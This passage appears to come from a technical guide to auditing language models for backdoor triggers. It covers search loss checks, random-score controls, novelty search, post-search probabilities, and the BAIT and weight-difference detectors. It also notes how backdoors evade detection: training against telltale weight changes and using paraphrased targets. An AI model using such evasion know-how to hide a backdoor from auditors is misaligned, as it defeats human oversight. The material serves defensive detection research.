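A low correlation can also mean that the best prompts are about equally good, or that the success rates are too noisy. To check, the auditor can split each prompt's replies into two halves and rank the prompts by their success rates in each half. If the two rankings are very different, even a perfect loss would correlate poorly with the measured rates.

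Gui and colleagues found that failures confined to the top of the ranking were rare in real data, and that ordinary ranking accuracy predicted them about as well as their specialised measure did. They studied reward models, which are trained to grade whole answers, so the result may not carry over to edit distance. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) is less reassuring. On 30 of 70 tests, using reward models to choose among 32 numbered answers to each question did worse than always taking the same number, although that number was the best one in hindsight. Accuracy on pairs also tracked the harm from bad choices better than correlation did, so it is worth calculating both.

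### Replace the loss with random numbers

The next check is to run the same search with random scores, keeping the prompt changes, the budget and the success test the same. If this version finds planted triggers as often as the original, the loss isn't helping.

Lehman and Stanley (2011) used this control in *Abandoning Objectives*, where they evolved programs to steer a simulated robot through a maze. They scored each program by how close the robot ended to the goal. In a moderately difficult maze, all 40 runs using this score found a solution, compared with 21 of 40 using random scores. In a harder maze, where the robot had to move away from the goal before reaching it, 3 of 40 runs succeeded with the distance score and 4 of 40 with random scores. The scoring rule was the same in both mazes, so only the comparison with random scores could show that it had stopped helping.

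For this test, a hill climber should draw new numbers for both prompts at each comparison, or one lucky low number will soon block almost every change.

### Rescore the winners and read their replies

The searcher should score the winning prompts again on newly sampled replies, because they may have won partly through lucky scores. The searcher should also test them on new user requests, since a prompt may work well only on the requests used in the search.

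*SPLICE* (2026), which searches for prompts that improve a model's accuracy, shows that gains on the examples used for selection can nearly vanish on new ones. In one experiment, the winning prompt scored 59.9 on the selection examples, compared with 54.0 for the starting prompt, but on new examples they scored 56.3 and 56.2. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), one score similarly rose from 0.40 to 0.80 during the search while scores on unseen examples levelled off.

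The auditor should then read the replies with the lowest losses, along with some random ones. Twenty of each may be enough to notice if the low-loss replies are stock phrases, refusals or repetitions of the prompt. Using an automatic judge instead is risky. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges performed close to chance on adversarial outputs, and that continued optimisation did not clearly make those outputs more harmful according to human raters.

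If a string produces the target, the auditor still has to find out whether somebody planted it. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) change the string's case or add punctuation, expecting a planted trigger to keep working and an accidental one to fail. A backdoor trained on near misses could also fail, so failure doesn't show that the string is accidental.

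### Change the loss or the search

Each repair has a cost:

| Change | What it repairs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Score the best-matching stretch of the reply | Extra text no longer hides the target | Long replies get more chances to match by accident |
| Use the smallest distance to several references | Successes in other words score better | Every reference adds accidental matches |
| Exclude prompts that contain the target | The search can't simply ask for the target | The trigger may contain an excluded word, and paraphrased requests still get through |
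| Rank by number of hits, then by distance | A near miss can't beat a success | A lucky hit can outrank a better prompt |
| Switch to success rate once hits appear | The search stops rewarding similar spelling | Comparisons take many more replies while hits are rare |
| Keep diverse candidates | One stock reply is less likely to trap the whole search | Part of the budget goes to prompts with poor scores |

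Ranking prompts by hits first makes the switch to success rate gradual. With five replies each, a prompt that succeeds 20 per cent of the time has a 67 per cent chance of at least one hit, so most comparisons soon depend on hits.

Suppose one prompt succeeds 20 per cent of the time and 1,000 others succeed only 1 per cent of the time. If the auditor sends each prompt five times, about 49 of the weaker prompts will get at least one hit. Sending every prompt with a hit another 50 times separates the better prompt from the rest, because it should average ten hits and the others half a hit. Once several prompts succeed tens of per cent of the time, the auditor can stop using edit distance.

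The ban on copying matters more when hits come first, because a prompt that asks for the target may get a hit every time. The program should apply the ban before it counts hits. It is also best to make one change at a time, repeat the planted-trigger test after each, and keep only the changes that help the search find more triggers.

### Look for new replies instead of close ones

Lehman and Stanley went further than keeping diverse candidates and ignored the goal while choosing which ones to keep. Their method, novelty search, rewards behaviour that differs from what the search has already seen. The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1,\ldots,\mu_k$:

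$$\text{novelty}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

The neighbours come from the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours that were unusually novel when they appeared. The program still checks every candidate for success, so that it can stop when one succeeds. In the maze, a behaviour was the robot's final position. In a prompt search, the behaviour could be the reply, and edit distance would measure how far one reply is from another instead of from the target.

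Novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs. But when Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, so that the robot could wander off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Searching with the distance score did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100.

A language model's replies are more like the open maze, because there is no limit to the different things it can say. Sorting replies into a dozen broad types might help. In the enclosed maze, novelty search still nearly always worked when it recorded only which of 16 large squares the robot ended in, although it took about three times as many attempts.

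Novelty search would not help much with a trigger that works only as a whole, because an unusual reply to a failing prompt brings the search no closer to the trigger. It is more promising when some intermediate replies lead toward the target but have a large edit distance to it.

### What a failed search shows

A failed search doesn't show that the model has no trigger. How much it should reassure the auditor depends on how often the search finds triggers that do exist. If the auditor's initial probability of a backdoor is $q$ and the detection rate is $d$, the probability after a failed search is

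$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+1-q}$$

With $q=0.10$ and $d=0.90$, the probability falls to about 1 per cent. With $d=0.20$, it falls only to about 8 per cent.

The planted-trigger test gives only a rough estimate of $d$. If the search finds 18 of 20 triggers, the estimate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 68 to 99 per cent. Even if it finds none, the detection rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

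More importantly, the estimate applies only to triggers like the planted ones. Shen and colleagues tested backdoors that required two phrases, one in the user's message and one in the system prompt. A search that changes only the user's message would miss such a backdoor, even if it had found every single-phrase trigger in the test. An auditor can report that the search usually finds short triggers in the user's message and found none in this model, but cannot extend that result to other kinds of trigger.

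Some backdoors may be undetectable in practice. Khilar reviews proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient examination of the weights will reveal. These proofs don't cover backdoors installed by training on poisoned data, which may always leave traces that an auditor with the weights could find.

### When the target is unknown

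All these tests measure edit distance to a target response, so they assume that the auditor knows the target or can guess it. Guessing may be hopeless, because one of the training models that Bhasin and colleagues used answers its trigger with "The area is a suburb of Metropolitan Detroit". Novelty search doesn't need a target, but somebody would have to read the unusual replies and recognise the planted one.

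Other methods avoid the problem if the auditor has more access:

| Method | What it looks for | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT, by Shen and colleagues | The target | Output probabilities and about 20 ordinary prompts |
| Bhasin and colleagues | The trigger and target together | Output probabilities, the tokenizer and a clean model for comparison |
| Khilar | One token of the trigger | The suspect's weights, its base model and about five clean fine-tuned models |

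BAIT relies on the links that backdoor training creates between the tokens of the target. It puts a candidate first token after each ordinary prompt, averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts, and adds the most likely token. It continues for up to 20 tokens, then does the same with every other first token in the vocabulary. It flags the model if any resulting sequence has an average token probability above 0.9.

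With only 20 prompts, the averages can favor a wrong token. In one case, the correct second token had an average probability of 0.17 and a wrong one had 0.26. BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when the choice is unclear. Here, the correct token led to a third token with a probability of 0.99, while the wrong one led to a third token with a probability of 0.17.

BAIT distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.98 (0.5 would be guessing). Five methods that had to search for both the trigger and the target averaged about 0.61. On the three OpenAI models, BAIT recovered two targets completely and five of the seven tokens in the third, although the interface showed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

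Text-only access is not enough. Even if a service let the auditor write the start of a reply, sampling one next token after each of 32,000 first tokens, for each of 20 prompts, would take 640,000 requests.

BAIT also assumes that the target is roughly the same text each time. Shen and colleagues trained one model on 10 paraphrases of the target and another on 20, poisoning a tenth of the examples. BAIT missed both backdoors, but the backdoors worked only about half the time. When they poisoned a fifth of the examples instead, the backdoors worked over 90 per cent of the time and BAIT detected both.

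If BAIT recovers a target, the auditor can go back to searching for the trigger with edit distance or, since the probabilities are available, with target likelihood.

Khilar's method looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. It subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens much more than others, so the method compares each token's measurement $a(k)$ with its mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ among clean models:

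$$z(k)=\frac{a(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-scoring token was "ledger". The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted. An auditor who knows one token of a two-token trigger could try every remaining candidate with a plain success test, because with a vocabulary of 24,000, only about 48,000 two-token triggers contain a given token.

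An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar penalised the telltale weight changes during backdoor training, the backdoor still worked every time, but the top token no longer belonged to the trigger. The models were also small, with at most half a billion parameters. Khilar quotes the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, which concludes that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Customers of a closed service can't use Khilar's method or the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues.
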